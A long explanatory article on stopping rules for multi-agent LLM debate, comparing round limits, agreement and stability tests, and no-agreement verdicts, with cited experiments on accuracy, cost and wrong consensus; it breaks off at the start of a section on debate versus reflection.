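# Stopping rules for multi-round AI deliberation: round limits, convergence tests and the no-agreement verdict

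## What a stopping rule decides in a multi-round AI deliberation

A multi-round AI deliberation is an exchange in which several AI agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and may then revise their own. Each agent is a large language model working from a prompt, sometimes with a role such as critic or reviewer. The agents may be copies of a single model or models from different companies. Researchers have tried such exchanges on arithmetic, examination questions, medical cases and program code, hoping that several agents will catch errors that one model alone would miss. The exchange does not end on its own, because an agent will give an updated answer every time it is asked for one. Whoever builds the system must therefore set a condition for ending the exchange, called the stopping rule.

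The simplest stopping rule is a round limit, a number of rounds fixed in advance. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found that almost all published systems have one, whatever other stopping rules they use. An agreement rule ends the deliberation when all agents, or a set share of them, give the same answer. A stability rule ends it when the answers stop changing between rounds, whether or not they match. Other rules rely on a judge, a model or person outside the exchange who scores it or gives a verdict on it.

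### The basic protocol

Many later systems copy or modify the procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Each agent first answers alone, and these answers make up round 0. The system then pastes every agent's answer and reasoning into the prompts of the others and asks each for an updated response. A round is one pass in which every agent states or revises its position. When the rounds end, the system combines the agents' positions, for example by majority vote, into a single answer called the aggregate.

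In *Meta-Moderator*, Hu, Wan and colleagues (2026) write the same steps formally. An agent's response in round 0 depends only on the question. In each later round *t*, it depends on the question and what the other agents wrote in round *t* − 1. All agents revise at once, so none sees another's answer from the current round before writing its own. If *H*ₜ is the transcript up to round *t*, the system's output is *F*(*H*ₜ), where *F* may be a vote or a judge. The designer has to choose both *F* and how to set *t*.

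Hu and colleagues count rounds from 0, whereas Du and colleagues label the independent answers "Round 1" in their illustrations, so "two rounds" may include one exchange in one paper and two in another.

Du and colleagues ran most of their experiments with three agents, two rounds and gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, an early ChatGPT model. On one hundred arithmetic problems, a single agent scored 67.0%, a majority vote among agents that never saw one another's work scored 69.0%, and debate scored 81.8%. On one hundred grade-school word problems, the scores were 77%, 81% and 85%, each with a reported uncertainty of about four points, so they are much weaker evidence that debate improves on a vote.

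They also considered whether a deliberation ends by itself. Debate resembles a game among several players, they wrote, where convergence is not guaranteed, but in practice their agents almost always came to share an answer. Prompts that made the agents more "stubborn" about their own solutions led to longer debates and better final answers. The wording changed only slightly, from asking for an update based on the other agents' opinions to asking the agent to use those opinions as additional advice. The length of a deliberation therefore depends partly on phrasing, and a round limit that suits one prompt may end the debate too early with another.

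### Cooperation, opposition and review

In the protocol above the agents cooperate on one answer, and their agreement is at least some evidence about the question. Other systems set agents against each other. Du and colleagues contrast their method with an earlier proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in which agents argue in turn and a human assesses the debate. A debater prompt in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) assigns each agent an answer to defend while an opponent defends the alternative, and a judge decides after reading the arguments without the debaters' private reasoning. An agreement rule fits this setting badly. Two agents who carry out such an assignment to the end will never agree, and their disagreement then reflects the assignment more than the difficulty of the question. (The same prompt also tells debaters to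 adopt valid points and converge on the best-supported conclusion, so the opposition is not pure.)

Agreement can still end a debate early. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes a critic that looks for safety violations in a model's response and a defender that disputes them. The debate ends at a round limit, or earlier if both place the response in the same risk band or start repeating themselves. In every case, a judge then issues the score.

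The remaining setting pairs a drafter with a reviewer. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) tests a version in which one agent gives a judgment, a critic challenges it over several turns, and the first agent's last judgment is the verdict. The prompt encourages the critic to disagree, so a remaining objection may show only that the critic followed instructions. A majority vote also makes little sense between two unequal roles. The reviewer's approval usually takes the place of agreement. For example, Tillmann describes a software-development system that closes each phase of work as soon as its two agents agree.

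### Stopping, answering and acting

When to stop, what answer to report and whether anyone should act on it are separate decisions, but a single test often settles all three. Under a unanimity rule, for example, the agents stop once their answers match and report the shared answer, and people treat the agreement as reason enough to act on it.

Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, illustrate how the choice of round can change the answer. Three agents answer a mathematical problem with 17, 17 and 13. After they exchange reasoning, one agent finds its error and the answers become 13, 17 and 13. The correct answer is 13, so a majority vote is wrong before the exchange and right after it.

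The choice of answer also affects accuracy, separately from the choice of when to stop. Hu and colleagues trained a moderator, a model that reads the agents' responses after each round and either continues the debate or stops it and gives an answer. With two Llama-3.1-8B debaters and at most five rounds, the trained moderator reached 67.2% on 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects. Accuracy was 63.6% when the researchers fixed the length at three rounds and the moderator chose only the answer, and 62.4% when it chose only the stopping point and a majority vote chose the answer. The exact ranking deserves little weight, because sampling error on 500 questions is about two points and one of the stopping-only variants equalled the full system on a set of 83 competition problems. The error counts are stronger evidence. With an untrained moderator, at least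 one debater had given the correct MMLU answer in 385 of the 500 cases, but the moderator reported a wrong answer in 77 of those. After training, a debater had given the correct answer in only 351 cases, but the moderator reported a wrong answer in just 15 of them, so the system gave the correct answer more often overall.

Deciding to stop is separate from deciding to act, because a system can stop for good reasons and still have no answer fit to use. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, point out that a system that acts whenever its agents agree never refers a case to a person or a stronger system, however doubtful the answer. Their method keeps a set of plausible answers and acts only if the set has one member. *TRACE* (2026), a proposed scheme for auditing what agents commit to, likewise treats deferral as an essential outcome and rejects agreement as a sufficient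 reason to stop. The argument for separating the two decisions is perhaps even stronger for questions of value. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) argues that disagreement on such questions may be a lasting property of the case, and proposes a separate layer that chooses between deciding, inquiring further and escalating.

A system can distinguish these decisions only if it records why it stopped. Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, labels every answer as consensus, no consensus, or capped. "Capped" means that the debate reached its limit before meeting any other criterion, so it remains unknown whether the agents would have agreed. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), a simulation of a twelve-member jury, makes the same distinction. It records a hung jury after three consecutive votes in which no juror changes sides, and it sets a separate maximum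 of 150 turns. This kind of hung jury is a no-agreement verdict, an explicit final output that the agents did not agree. A full no-agreement verdict also lists the remaining positions.

### How a stopping rule can fail

A stopping rule can end a deliberation too early or let it run for rounds that change nothing, and the same round limit may do both on different problems. Ruan and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-R1 took an average of 2.0 rounds to converge for grade-school mathematics problems (the GSM8K benchmark), 2.3 for MMLU and 4.1 for AIME, a mathematics competition. A limit of four rounds is about twice what the easy problems need and slightly less than the average AIME problem needs. These figures don't measure whether the shared answer was correct.

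Adaptive rules can waste rounds too. Morandi's rule stops the debate based on a judge's score for agreement, and was tested with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agents. On GSM8K it averaged 4.06 model calls per question with 97.0% accuracy, compared with 15 calls and 99.0% accuracy for five fixed rounds. On MMLU the judge's scores did not separate correct from incorrect agreement. The rule ran to its limit of eight rounds on 99.5% of questions and used 2.1 times as many model calls as the fixed debate, for practically the same accuracy.

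Extra rounds do not reliably correct an early error either. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared 3,211 failed debates among open-weight models with 500 successful ones. They found premature consensus, in which agents settle on an answer too soon, in 71% of the failures and 20% of the successes. Once agents had agreed on a mistaken reading of the question, further discussion often preserved it. Pitre and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not establish that early agreement caused the failures.

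This leads to wrong consensus, in which all agents agree on a false answer. Du and colleagues had already seen it in 2023, with models that confidently affirmed the shared error, and Wang and colleagues found it in 23.9% of the cases in which their agents had initially disagreed. It is hard to guard against because the final answers look exactly like those of a successful deliberation. The agents may also agree less than their answers suggest. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports on the internal activations of agents that gave in to a unanimous majority. In three of the four models tested, one method of reading the activations still found the premise behind an abandoned answer, although the agents no longer stated it.

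A rule can also hide a split behind a majority vote. If five agents divide three to two, the vote yields one answer, with a confidence of 60% if the system reports one. Jiang (2026), in *DiscoUQ*, objects that this treats every three-to-two split alike, whether the minority argued weakly or brought in evidence that the majority overlooked. Jiang had five Qwen3.5-27B agents answer 2,750 questions independently and then scored the structure of their disagreements. With the vote count alone, the probability that a correct majority received a higher confidence score than an incorrect one was 0.770. Adding the information about disagreements raised it to 0.802. The gain is modest, and the vote margin already provided most of the useful information.

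A split is not always a warning. According to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), when twenty advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certainly correct, yet at least two advisers stand on each side in about 61% of cases. These figures depend on the advisers' errors being independent, which may be roughly true in round 0 but is much less plausible once agents have read one another's answers.

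### A constructed example

This invented example shows how much can depend on the stopping rule. Three agents choose between answers A and B. They answer A, A, B in round 0; A, B, B in rounds 1, 2 and 3; and B, B, B in round 4. Four systems each apply their own stopping rule to this same deliberation.

| Rule | Stops at | Positions | Output | Agent answers used | If A is true | If B is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
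| Majority vote, no exchange | Round 0 | A A B | A | 3 | Right | Wrong |
| Limit of two rounds after round 0, then majority vote | Round 2 | A B B | B | 9 | Wrong | Right |
| Stability rule, two unchanged transitions | Round 3 | A B B | Split reported | 12 | No false answer; the minority is right | No false answer; the majority is right |
| Agreement rule, unanimity | Round 4 | B B B | B | 15 | Wrong consensus | Right |

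Suppose A is true. The vote at round 0 is then correct and takes the least computation, and every later round does damage. The two-round limit gives a false answer by two votes to one. The agreement rule gives the same false answer but makes it look certain, and it takes five times as much computation as the first vote. The stability rule preserves the one correct agent's dissent, which a person reviewing the case could still consider.

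Now suppose B is true. The vote at round 0 stops too early. The two-round limit gives the right answer, though a vote after round 1 would have done so with three fewer answers from the agents. The agreement rule also gives the right answer but takes two more rounds than the limit. The stability rule gives no answer, although a majority had already reached one. If the case then goes to a person, they spend time on a question the agents would have settled in one more round.

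Each of the three rules that return an answer gives one right answer and one wrong one. The reported split is always accurate but leaves the question unanswered, and its value depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with a referral.

Small changes to the rules would alter the table. If a majority vote followed the stability rule, the result would be B and the table would no longer show the split. If the stability rule required three unchanged transitions, it could not stop before round 7. The definition of agreement matters just as much. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) compares thresholds of more than 50%, more than 66% and unanimity, and two agents out of three satisfy the first two. An agreement rule with either of those thresholds would have stopped at round 0 and reported A.

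Across six datasets, Pitre and colleagues found that 20.7% of debates went from a wrong initial majority to a right final answer, as in the example with B true, and 3.6% went from right to wrong, as with A true. On a dataset of ethical judgments, 3.3% went from wrong to right and 12.3% from right to wrong. The largest group overall, 40.6% of debates, began with a wrong majority and ended with a wrong answer, so waiting for the last round in those debates gained nothing over a vote at round 0.

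## Fixed round limits and the effect of adding rounds

Setting a round limit in advance caps the computation and time a deliberation can use. With *n* agents and a limit of *T* rounds after round 0, the system collects at most *n*(*T* + 1) answers, so five agents with a limit of five rounds produce no more than 30. Running two systems for the same number of rounds on every question also lets researchers rule out extra rounds as the cause of a difference in accuracy.

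The amount of reading can grow faster than the number of contributions. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had three agents speak in turn for four rounds, each reading everything said before its turn. That makes 12 contributions and 66 readings of earlier contributions (0 + 1 + 2 + ... + 11). Eight rounds would make 24 contributions and 276 readings, so doubling the limit would roughly quadruple the reading.

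A fixed round limit ends the deliberation whether or not the agents' positions are still changing. A designer who sets one assumes that further rounds would not be worth running. That assumption depends on whether another round improves the answer on average, and researchers have published one proof that it does and one that it does not.

### The martingale result

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, model each agent as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The probability that an agent gives an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. (In the full version, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with these weights and then draws its answer from them, which gives the same share on average.) In each round, the agent reads the previous answers of its neighbours (the agents it can see, including itself) and adds one unit of weight to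 an answer for each neighbour that gave it.

Suppose an agent's weights add up to *S*, and a share *p* of them lies on the right answer. If it reads *n* answers, each right with probability *p*, it will read *np* right answers on average. Its expected share after the update is

(*pS* + *np*) / (*S* + *n*) = *p*.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its present value. In this model, an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, so another round is not expected to raise or lower that belief.

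Agents' beliefs still change in individual deliberations. If three agents each start with a weight of 7 on the right answer and 3 on a wrong one, all three answer correctly with probability 0.343, and each agent's belief in the right answer then rises from 70% to 10/13, or about 77%. It falls to 69% if two answer correctly (probability 0.441), to 62% if one does (0.189) and to 54% if none does (0.027). The average over all four cases, weighted by probability, is still 70%.

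The proof requires the average belief among an agent's neighbours to equal the agent's own. Identical agents who all see one another meet this condition because they start with the same weights and add the same counts. An agent that sees only its own earlier answers also meets it. In a line of three agents or a ring of four, the condition can fail after one round because the agents don't all read the same answers. For agents with different beliefs who all see one another, Choi and colleagues prove the weaker result that the pooled belief is a martingale if every agent has the same total weight, although any one agent's belief may drift.

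The result holds because these agents update by counting answers, so a wrong answer carries as much weight as a right one. If agents could recognise a sound argument, right answers would influence them more than wrong ones, and their expected belief in the right answer would rise. The proof does not settle whether language models can do this, so experiments are needed to find out.

### How a group can get worse while its members do not

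If individual accuracy stays constant, group accuracy can still fall. Take three independent agents, each right 70% of the time. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

The vote is therefore right 78.4% of the time. It beats the individual agents because they tend to err on different questions, so two right agents can outvote a wrong one. Now suppose that debate makes the three agents unanimous on every question, while each is still right 70% of the time. The vote then returns their shared answer, so it is also right 70% of the time. Debate has lowered the group's accuracy by 8.4 points, although no agent has become less accurate. The drop is larger for larger groups, because a vote is right 83.7% of the time with five such agents and 87.4% with seven, and unanimity lowers both figures to 70%.

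A majority vote loses the most accuracy when the agents are unanimous, but the loss starts earlier. In the example with weights of 7 and 3, a majority vote after one exchange would be right 78.0% of the time, slightly down from 78.4%, even though the agents are still right 70% of the time on average. They now share a belief that is higher in some deliberations and lower in others, and the vote loses more accuracy in the low ones than it gains in the high ones.

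Voting can reduce accuracy on hard questions. If there are two possible answers and each agent is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of three independent agents is right only 35.2% of the time, because voting amplifies whichever answer is more common. Agents who became unanimous and stayed at 40% would do better. For this reason, Choi and colleagues assume in their theorem on voting that the right answer is the most probable one. Their general bound is loose for small groups. With two answers at 70% and 30%, it applies only with 13 or more agents, though by direct calculation voting already helps with three.

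### What happened in the experiments

Choi and colleagues tested five agents on seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, grade-school word problems, professional medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense and human preferences between responses. Each set had 100 to 300 questions. The agents were copies of Qwen2.5-7B or of Llama-3.1-8B, both small open models from 2024. In one design every agent read all the answers, in another each read only some, and in a third a central agent combined the answers and wrote the update. The table gives the accuracy of the aggregate in per cent, averaged over the seven benchmarks.

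| Model and design | Vote at round 0 | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, all answers visible | 76.9 | 73.8 | 71.1 | 70.5 |
| Qwen, some answers visible | 76.9 | 73.3 | 72.2 | 71.6 |
| Qwen, central agent | 76.9 | 65.5 | 66.1 | 66.7 |
| Llama, all answers visible | 72.4 | 69.3 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| Llama, some answers visible | 72.4 | 69.9 | 67.9 | 67.5 |
| Llama, central agent | 72.4 | 60.9 | 60.5 | 56.7 |

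The vote had the best average in every row, although it used 5 answers, compared with 30 for five rounds of full debate. Going from two rounds to five lowered accuracy in five of the six rows.

Debate's shortfall in these averages comes from only some of the benchmarks. When Qwen agents saw all the answers, the whole shortfall after two rounds came from arithmetic (76.0% against 99.0% for the vote) and word problems (88.7% against 94.0%). On the other five benchmarks, debate equalled or beat the vote, by 1.3 points on average. With Llama agents, the vote scored higher on five of the seven benchmarks.

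Choi and colleagues also checked the martingale by tracking the average accuracy of the individual agents from round to round. They describe the curves as essentially flat. Some are flat, such as Qwen's on professional medicine, which stays at 80% through all five rounds, but on formal logic Qwen falls from 49.4% to 40.5%. The series also begins at round 1. A single Qwen agent scored 81.4% on arithmetic, but the five agents averaged only 54.0% in the first recorded round. On word problems the figures are 87.1% and 77.4%. If round 1 is the first exchange, as the paper's notation implies, the largest change was a drop in accuracy before the check began. The martingale therefore seems to describe the later rounds better than the first one.

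Adding rounds changed the scores of stronger models less. Three GPT-4 agents scored 98.7%, 98.7% and 98.3% on arithmetic after one, two and three rounds, slightly below the vote's 99.7%. On common-sense questions they scored 87.9%, 87.8% and 87.8%, slightly above the vote's 87.2%.

One variant shows how much a bias toward the truth would help. The researchers froze each agent as soon as it gave the right answer, so later rounds could not change that answer. With Qwen on formal logic, accuracy after five rounds rose from 50.0% to 68.3%. No real system can do this, because it requires the answer key. The researchers therefore tried two substitutes that don't need the key. In one, agents kept any answer that matched the previous majority. In the other, they adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both changes improved debate, but with all answers visible the best average was 76.3%, just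 below the 76.9% from a vote with no debate.

The method used to extract answers can reverse the comparison between debate and voting. On word problems, with the extraction method of Du and colleagues, Qwen agents scored 75.3% after debate and 67.0% by vote. When Choi and colleagues required every agent to state its final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%. Some of the advantage that earlier work found for debate may therefore have come from agents restating correct answers that the parser had failed to recognise in a form it could read.

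### The theorem that debate beats the first vote

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *Meta-Moderator*, reach the opposite conclusion in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*. Their theorem states that, under their model, the vote after the debate is more likely to be right than the vote at round 0. In the model, an agent answers a task through some interpretation of it, called a latent concept. One concept is true, and an agent reasoning from it is more likely to answer correctly. Each agent reads the others' responses and uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about which concept is true.

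The argument depends heavily on the assumption that at least one response in round 0 is a correct seed, meaning that it is more probable under the true concept than under any other. Without a seed, the agents have nothing correct to spread. The assumption therefore excludes questions on which all agents begin with the same mistake, which are the ones where a group most needs help.

The agents' responses must also be independent given the concept. Each agent can then multiply the likelihoods of the responses, treating each as separate evidence. But once agents have read one another's responses, a copied answer counts twice. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that copying or strong shared biases may break the independence assumption, but consider it reasonable when agents respond in parallel.

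Even if both assumptions hold, the other agents' responses can outweigh the seed. Suppose the seed is twice as probable under the true concept as under a rival, while two other responses are each three times as probable under the rival. Multiplying these ratios gives 2 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, so a reader who follows Bayes' rule moves toward the wrong concept. The proof compares a set of responses that contains a seed with a set that doesn't. This comparison is safe if the remaining responses are equally favourable in both sets, but it does not show that accuracy rises from one round to the next, which the following step of the proof requires.

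The last step has a larger gap. Hu and colleagues bound the accuracy of the first vote by the average accuracy of the individual agents plus a term for "minor discrepancies", which they expect to be negligible in large groups. But that term includes the whole advantage of voting over the average agent. For three independent agents with 70% accuracy, the advantage is 8.4 percentage points. For seven it is 17.4, and it approaches 30 as the group grows. Seven agents who end up unanimous would therefore have to raise their individual accuracy from 70% to more than 87.4% to beat their first vote. At best, the argument gives conditions under which individual agents improve, and the claim about the vote does not follow from that.

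The experiments are more favourable to debate than those of Choi and colleagues. Seven copies of a model debated for up to ten rounds, stopping earlier if they all agreed. Across 22 combinations of model and benchmark, debate scored higher than a simple majority vote in 15, lower in 6 and the same in 1. Gemini-2.0-Flash gained on all six benchmarks. Its largest gain, from 77.8% to 81.8%, was on LLMBar, a test of judging which of two responses follows an instruction better.

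The largest difference in the table is a drop for Llama-3.1-8B on BIG-Bench, here a set of statements about sport that the agents had to judge as plausible or not. Llama-3.1-8B scored 81.8% by majority vote and 74.0% after debate, while a single agent scored 78.7%. The reported margins are all below three points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Hu and colleagues write that debate has little to add on simpler tasks, where agents mostly agree from the start. That would explain a gain close to zero, but hardly a fall of nearly eight points.

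A loss of independence is a more likely explanation. On JudgeBench, another of their benchmarks, the number of correct agents varied fairly widely at round 0, but by round 2 it was mostly either zero or all seven. The researchers saw similar convergence on the other datasets. When agents converge like this, a vote has almost no independent errors to cancel out.

The experimental results in the two papers conflict less than the theorems do. All six losses in Hu and colleagues' table were by Llama and Qwen models, and the Gemini and Gemma models never lost. Choi and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in their main experiments. Capability alone doesn't explain the difference between families, because Gemma-3-4B was usually the weakest model in Hu and colleagues' comparison. Some models may give up right answers more readily than others. If so, a result from one family is weak evidence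 about the best round limit for another.

### Accuracy by round in other studies

Longer discussions did not steadily improve accuracy on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. In *Voting or Consensus?*, three Llama 3 agents talked for between one and ten rounds before a simple vote, with three runs at each length. A line fitted to the results slopes slightly downwards, but accuracy jumps between nine and ten rounds, so the trend is weak compared with the variation around it. The agents could recall messages from no more than two turns back, so the result does not show how they would perform with all ten rounds of discussion to draw on. With the number of rounds fixed at three, accuracy trended slightly upwards as agents were added.

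Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) came to the same view in *M3MAD-Bench*, which covers a much wider range of tasks, with nine models and 13 datasets. They conclude that more rounds offer little benefit, while more agents generally help. Three agents debating for two rounds beat a vote among five independent answers for four of the five models tested on text, but by no more than 1.3 points on average, and the debate needed more answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, debate scored below the vote for all five models; GPT-4o-mini, for example, scored 38.1% with debate and 43.3% with the vote.

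Xu and colleagues found that more rounds do help on GPQA-Diamond, a particularly hard selection from the same set. In a pilot on 50 questions, the accuracy of the majority answer rose mostly between rounds 1 and 4 and gained little afterwards. The share of questions on which all three agents agreed levelled off at about the same point, so they chose four rounds for their main experiments. With 50 questions, the sampling error on any one team's accuracy is about seven percentage points. The pilot is therefore good enough for choosing a limit, but less reliable as a guide to the exact shape of the curve.

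Much of the difference between these two results probably comes from what happens before the first vote. The agents in the pilot spoke in turn, so only the first speaker in round 1 answered alone. The second had read the first agent's answer, and the third had read both. The vote after round 1 was therefore not among independent agents, and later rounds had more errors to correct. If the three agents had first answered separately, the curve might have started higher and risen less.

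The teams also differed. Xu and colleagues combined two copies of a weaker model with one stronger model, for example GPT-4o-mini with Gemini 3 Flash, so the weaker agents could learn from the stronger one. A team of three copies of one model has no stronger member to learn from. However, the stronger model's answer did not always prevail. In Xu and colleagues' main experiments, it prevailed in disagreements 21 percentage points more often when the stronger model spoke first than when it spoke last, and the team's accuracy was 2.3 points higher.

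One of their transcripts shows when extra rounds are useful. The question was which measurement determines the dimensions of a machine key, the small part that locks a wheel to a shaft. When asked alone, the stronger model correctly chose the shaft's diameter. In the debate, it answered after two weaker agents who had both chosen the key's thickness, and it adopted their answer at once. All three then repeated the error until the last round. When the researchers prompted the stronger model to be less agreeable, it defended its own answer in round 1, and both weaker agents switched to it in round 2. Both debates had the same number of rounds, but the later rounds helped only in the one where an agent still held the right answer after round 1.

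The measured benefit of debate also depends on what it is compared with. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025), pairs of small models decided whether behaviour in about 2,600 short stories fitted the social norms of 75 countries. Both agents answered, exchanged feedback once and answered again. If they still disagreed, a larger model made the final decision. The final decision was more accurate than a single model's in 20 of 21 pairings. The individual agents improved too. When Gemma-2 debated with Llama-3, for instance, Gemma-2's accuracy rose from 68.9% to 76.7% and Llama-3's from 63.7% to 66.5%. These results show that a first exchange can make individual agents more accurate, at least when they come from different models and may know different things. They don't show whether debate beats voting, because a majority vote can't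 settle a disagreement between two agents.

Some of that improvement came from models reviewing their own answers. Ki and colleagues also asked each model to comment on its own answer and then revise it, with no partner. All seven small models gained between 0.8 and 3.6 points. Gemma-2 rose to 72.5%, a gain nearly half as large as the one it made in debate with Llama-3. The martingale model predicts no gain, because an agent that reads only its own answers meets the condition of the proof. Real agents evidently do more than count answers when they reread their work.

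The evidence that a first or second exchange helps is thus mixed, and it depends on the models and on whether the agents began independently. There is little evidence for going much further. Hu and colleagues found that continuing to round 10, instead of stopping when their stability test first allowed it (between rounds 2 and 8), added at most about one point. For identical agents who can answer separately, any higher limit has to beat a vote at round 0. The case for three or four rounds is stronger for teams that speak in turn or mix weak and strong models. Most of these experiments used small or older models, so a designer working with the strongest current ones would need to measure the effect of adding rounds again.

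### Whether the agents know how many rounds remain

A round limit might also affect a deliberation if the agents know about it in advance. An agent told that it is on its last turn could concede so that the group finishes in agreement. It could also keep its position because it will have no further chance to persuade the others. Either reaction would change the answers even if the number of rounds stayed the same.

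The experiments above provide little evidence about the effect of a deadline, because their prompts do not mention one. Choi and colleagues ask the agents in every round to revise their opinion and give their "final answer", as if each round were the last. Xu and colleagues ask for an updated answer without saying how many rounds will follow. To isolate the effect of a deadline, researchers would have to keep the number of rounds the same and tell only some of the groups when the exchange will end. Neither team did this, so their results describe agents that were not told when deliberation would end.

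## Stopping when the agents agree, and the problem of wrong consensus

An agreement rule lets the length of a deliberation depend on the question. After each round *t*, the system counts how many of the *n* agents gave the most common answer. It ends the deliberation the first time this count, *m*ₜ, makes *m*ₜ/*n* reach a threshold *q*. A unanimity rule sets *q* to 1, and a supermajority rule sets it between one half and 1.

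With three agents, two matching answers satisfy a supermajority threshold of more than 66%, as in the constructed example above. If the question has only two possible answers, at least two of the three agents must match at round 0, so they can deliberate only if the stopping rule requires unanimity.

Agents may never agree, so an agreement rule also needs a round limit and a fallback for when they reach it. *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a study of debate on legal questions, requires unanimity during the debate but accepts a supermajority at the limit. Wang and colleagues, who tested unanimity as a baseline for their own method, had the system act on the last round's answer if the agents still disagreed.

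### Agreement usually comes early

The rule is attractive because it reduces the number of answers the agents have to generate. In the main experiment by Wang and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B answered questions in eight fields from MMLU-Pro, an examination benchmark with ten options per question. They answered first alone (round 0) and then in up to three rounds of exchange. In mathematics, 60.8% of questions stopped at round 0 and another 31.8% after one exchange. Law had the least early agreement, with 34.2% stopping at round 0 and 38.3% after one exchange. Running every round takes 12 answers per question. Stopping at unanimity took fewer, with averages ranging from 4.3 in economics to 6.2 in law, including the questions that ran to the limit.

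Stopping early also greatly reduces the amount of text the agents read. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran teams of ten identical agents for three rounds, in which each agent read the reasoning of the other nine. With Qwen2.5-7B on hard arithmetic problems, debate used 18,240 tokens per problem, compared with 5,396 when the same agents revised their own answers without seeing each other's. Almost all of the extra tokens were text that the agents read.

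### What agreement is worth as evidence

In the earlier example, three independent agents are each right 70% of the time. On questions with two possible answers, all three are right 34.3% of the time and all three are wrong 2.7% of the time. When they agree, they are therefore right 92.7% of the time, compared with 70% for a single agent.

If one agent works out the answer and the other two adopt it, the agreed answer is right 70% of the time. If two agents work independently and the third adopts their answer whenever they match, the agreed answer is right 84.5% of the time. The final answers show three matching votes whether they reflect one, two or three independent judgments.

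Agents' errors can be correlated before any exchange begins. If three agents answered ten-option questions independently, each with 70% accuracy and errors spread evenly over the nine wrong options, fewer than one in a thousand of their unanimous answers would be wrong. The three models in the MMLU-Pro experiment averaged about 72% accuracy when answering alone. They agreed at round 0 on 2,195 of 4,158 test questions, and 117 of those questions, or 5.3%, ended in wrong consensus.

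Hard questions alone cannot explain that figure. Three agents guessing at random on every question would all choose the same wrong option only 0.9% of the time, but the 117 cases are 2.8% of the test set. The three models evidently tend to choose some of the same wrong options, though they come from different companies. Errors in the benchmark's answer key could also explain some of the cases, because a correct unanimous answer would then count as wrong.

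### How often the agreement is wrong

The agents disagreed at round 0 on the other 1,963 questions. Wang and colleagues found that 469 of these (23.9%) had ended in wrong consensus by round 3. The table gives the results by field. The accuracy figures for answers stopped on agreement cover only questions on which the agents agreed before the last round.

| Field | Disputed at round 0 | Share of disputed ending in wrong consensus | Accuracy when stopped on agreement | Majority vote at round 0 | Majority vote at round 3 |
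|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 256 | 12.1% | 94.9% | 92.2% | 94.2% |
| Physics | 313 | 16.0% | 90.9% | 84.0% | 89.9% |
| Chemistry | 288 | 19.1% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 88.6% |
| Engineering | 312 | 24.0% | 82.6% | 67.6% | 80.0% |
| Economics | 135 | 25.9% | 87.9% | 85.7% | 87.4% |
| Health | 145 | 31.7% | 84.8% | 79.3% | 80.7% |
| Psychology | 126 | 33.3% | 83.7% | 81.5% | 82.3% |
| Law | 388 | 34.8% | 67.9% | 60.8% | 66.7% |

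Frequent early agreement in a field does not mean that its disputes will be resolved correctly. The agents agreed at round 0 more often in psychology than in mathematics, yet a dispute in psychology was almost three times as likely to end in wrong consensus. A lower round limit would not have prevented most cases of wrong consensus, because 278 of the 469 had already reached it after the first exchange.

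A system should record the round in which its agents agreed, because a unanimous vote deserves much less trust if it followed a dispute. Agreement at round 0 was wrong about 5% of the time, while agreement reached after a dispute was wrong about 25% of the time. Disputed questions are harder, so the gap does not measure harm done by the exchange.

The agents reached a wrong consensus on 586 questions, and on 469 of these (80%) they had openly disagreed at round 0. Many of the 469 would also have been wrong under a majority vote at round 0, so debate did not spoil a correct answer in every case. Overall it corrected more answers than it spoiled, since the majority vote improved between round 0 and round 3 in every field. The early disagreement was a crude warning of wrong consensus, because the agents had also disagreed on 1,494 questions that did not end in one. The final answers no longer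 showed that disagreement, but prediction sets built from the agents' stated probabilities still flagged most of the wrong consensuses.

A second team, with Amazon Nova Pro in place of Qwen-3, had similar results. In five of the fields, it reached a wrong consensus on 14.5% of all questions, and the original team did so on 13.7%. The original team did worse on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, where it reached a wrong consensus on 35.1% of disputed questions. When its agents stopped because they agreed, their answer was right 75.6% of the time.

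### Debate compared with reflection alone

An agent may change its answer because of what another agent wrote, or just because it reconsidered the question. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by running every question under two conditions. In the debate condition, each of three identical agents received a message containing its own previous response and those of the other two. In the reflection condition, each agent received the same message without the others' responses, for the same number of rounds. Any difference between the conditions must therefore come from the other agents' responses.

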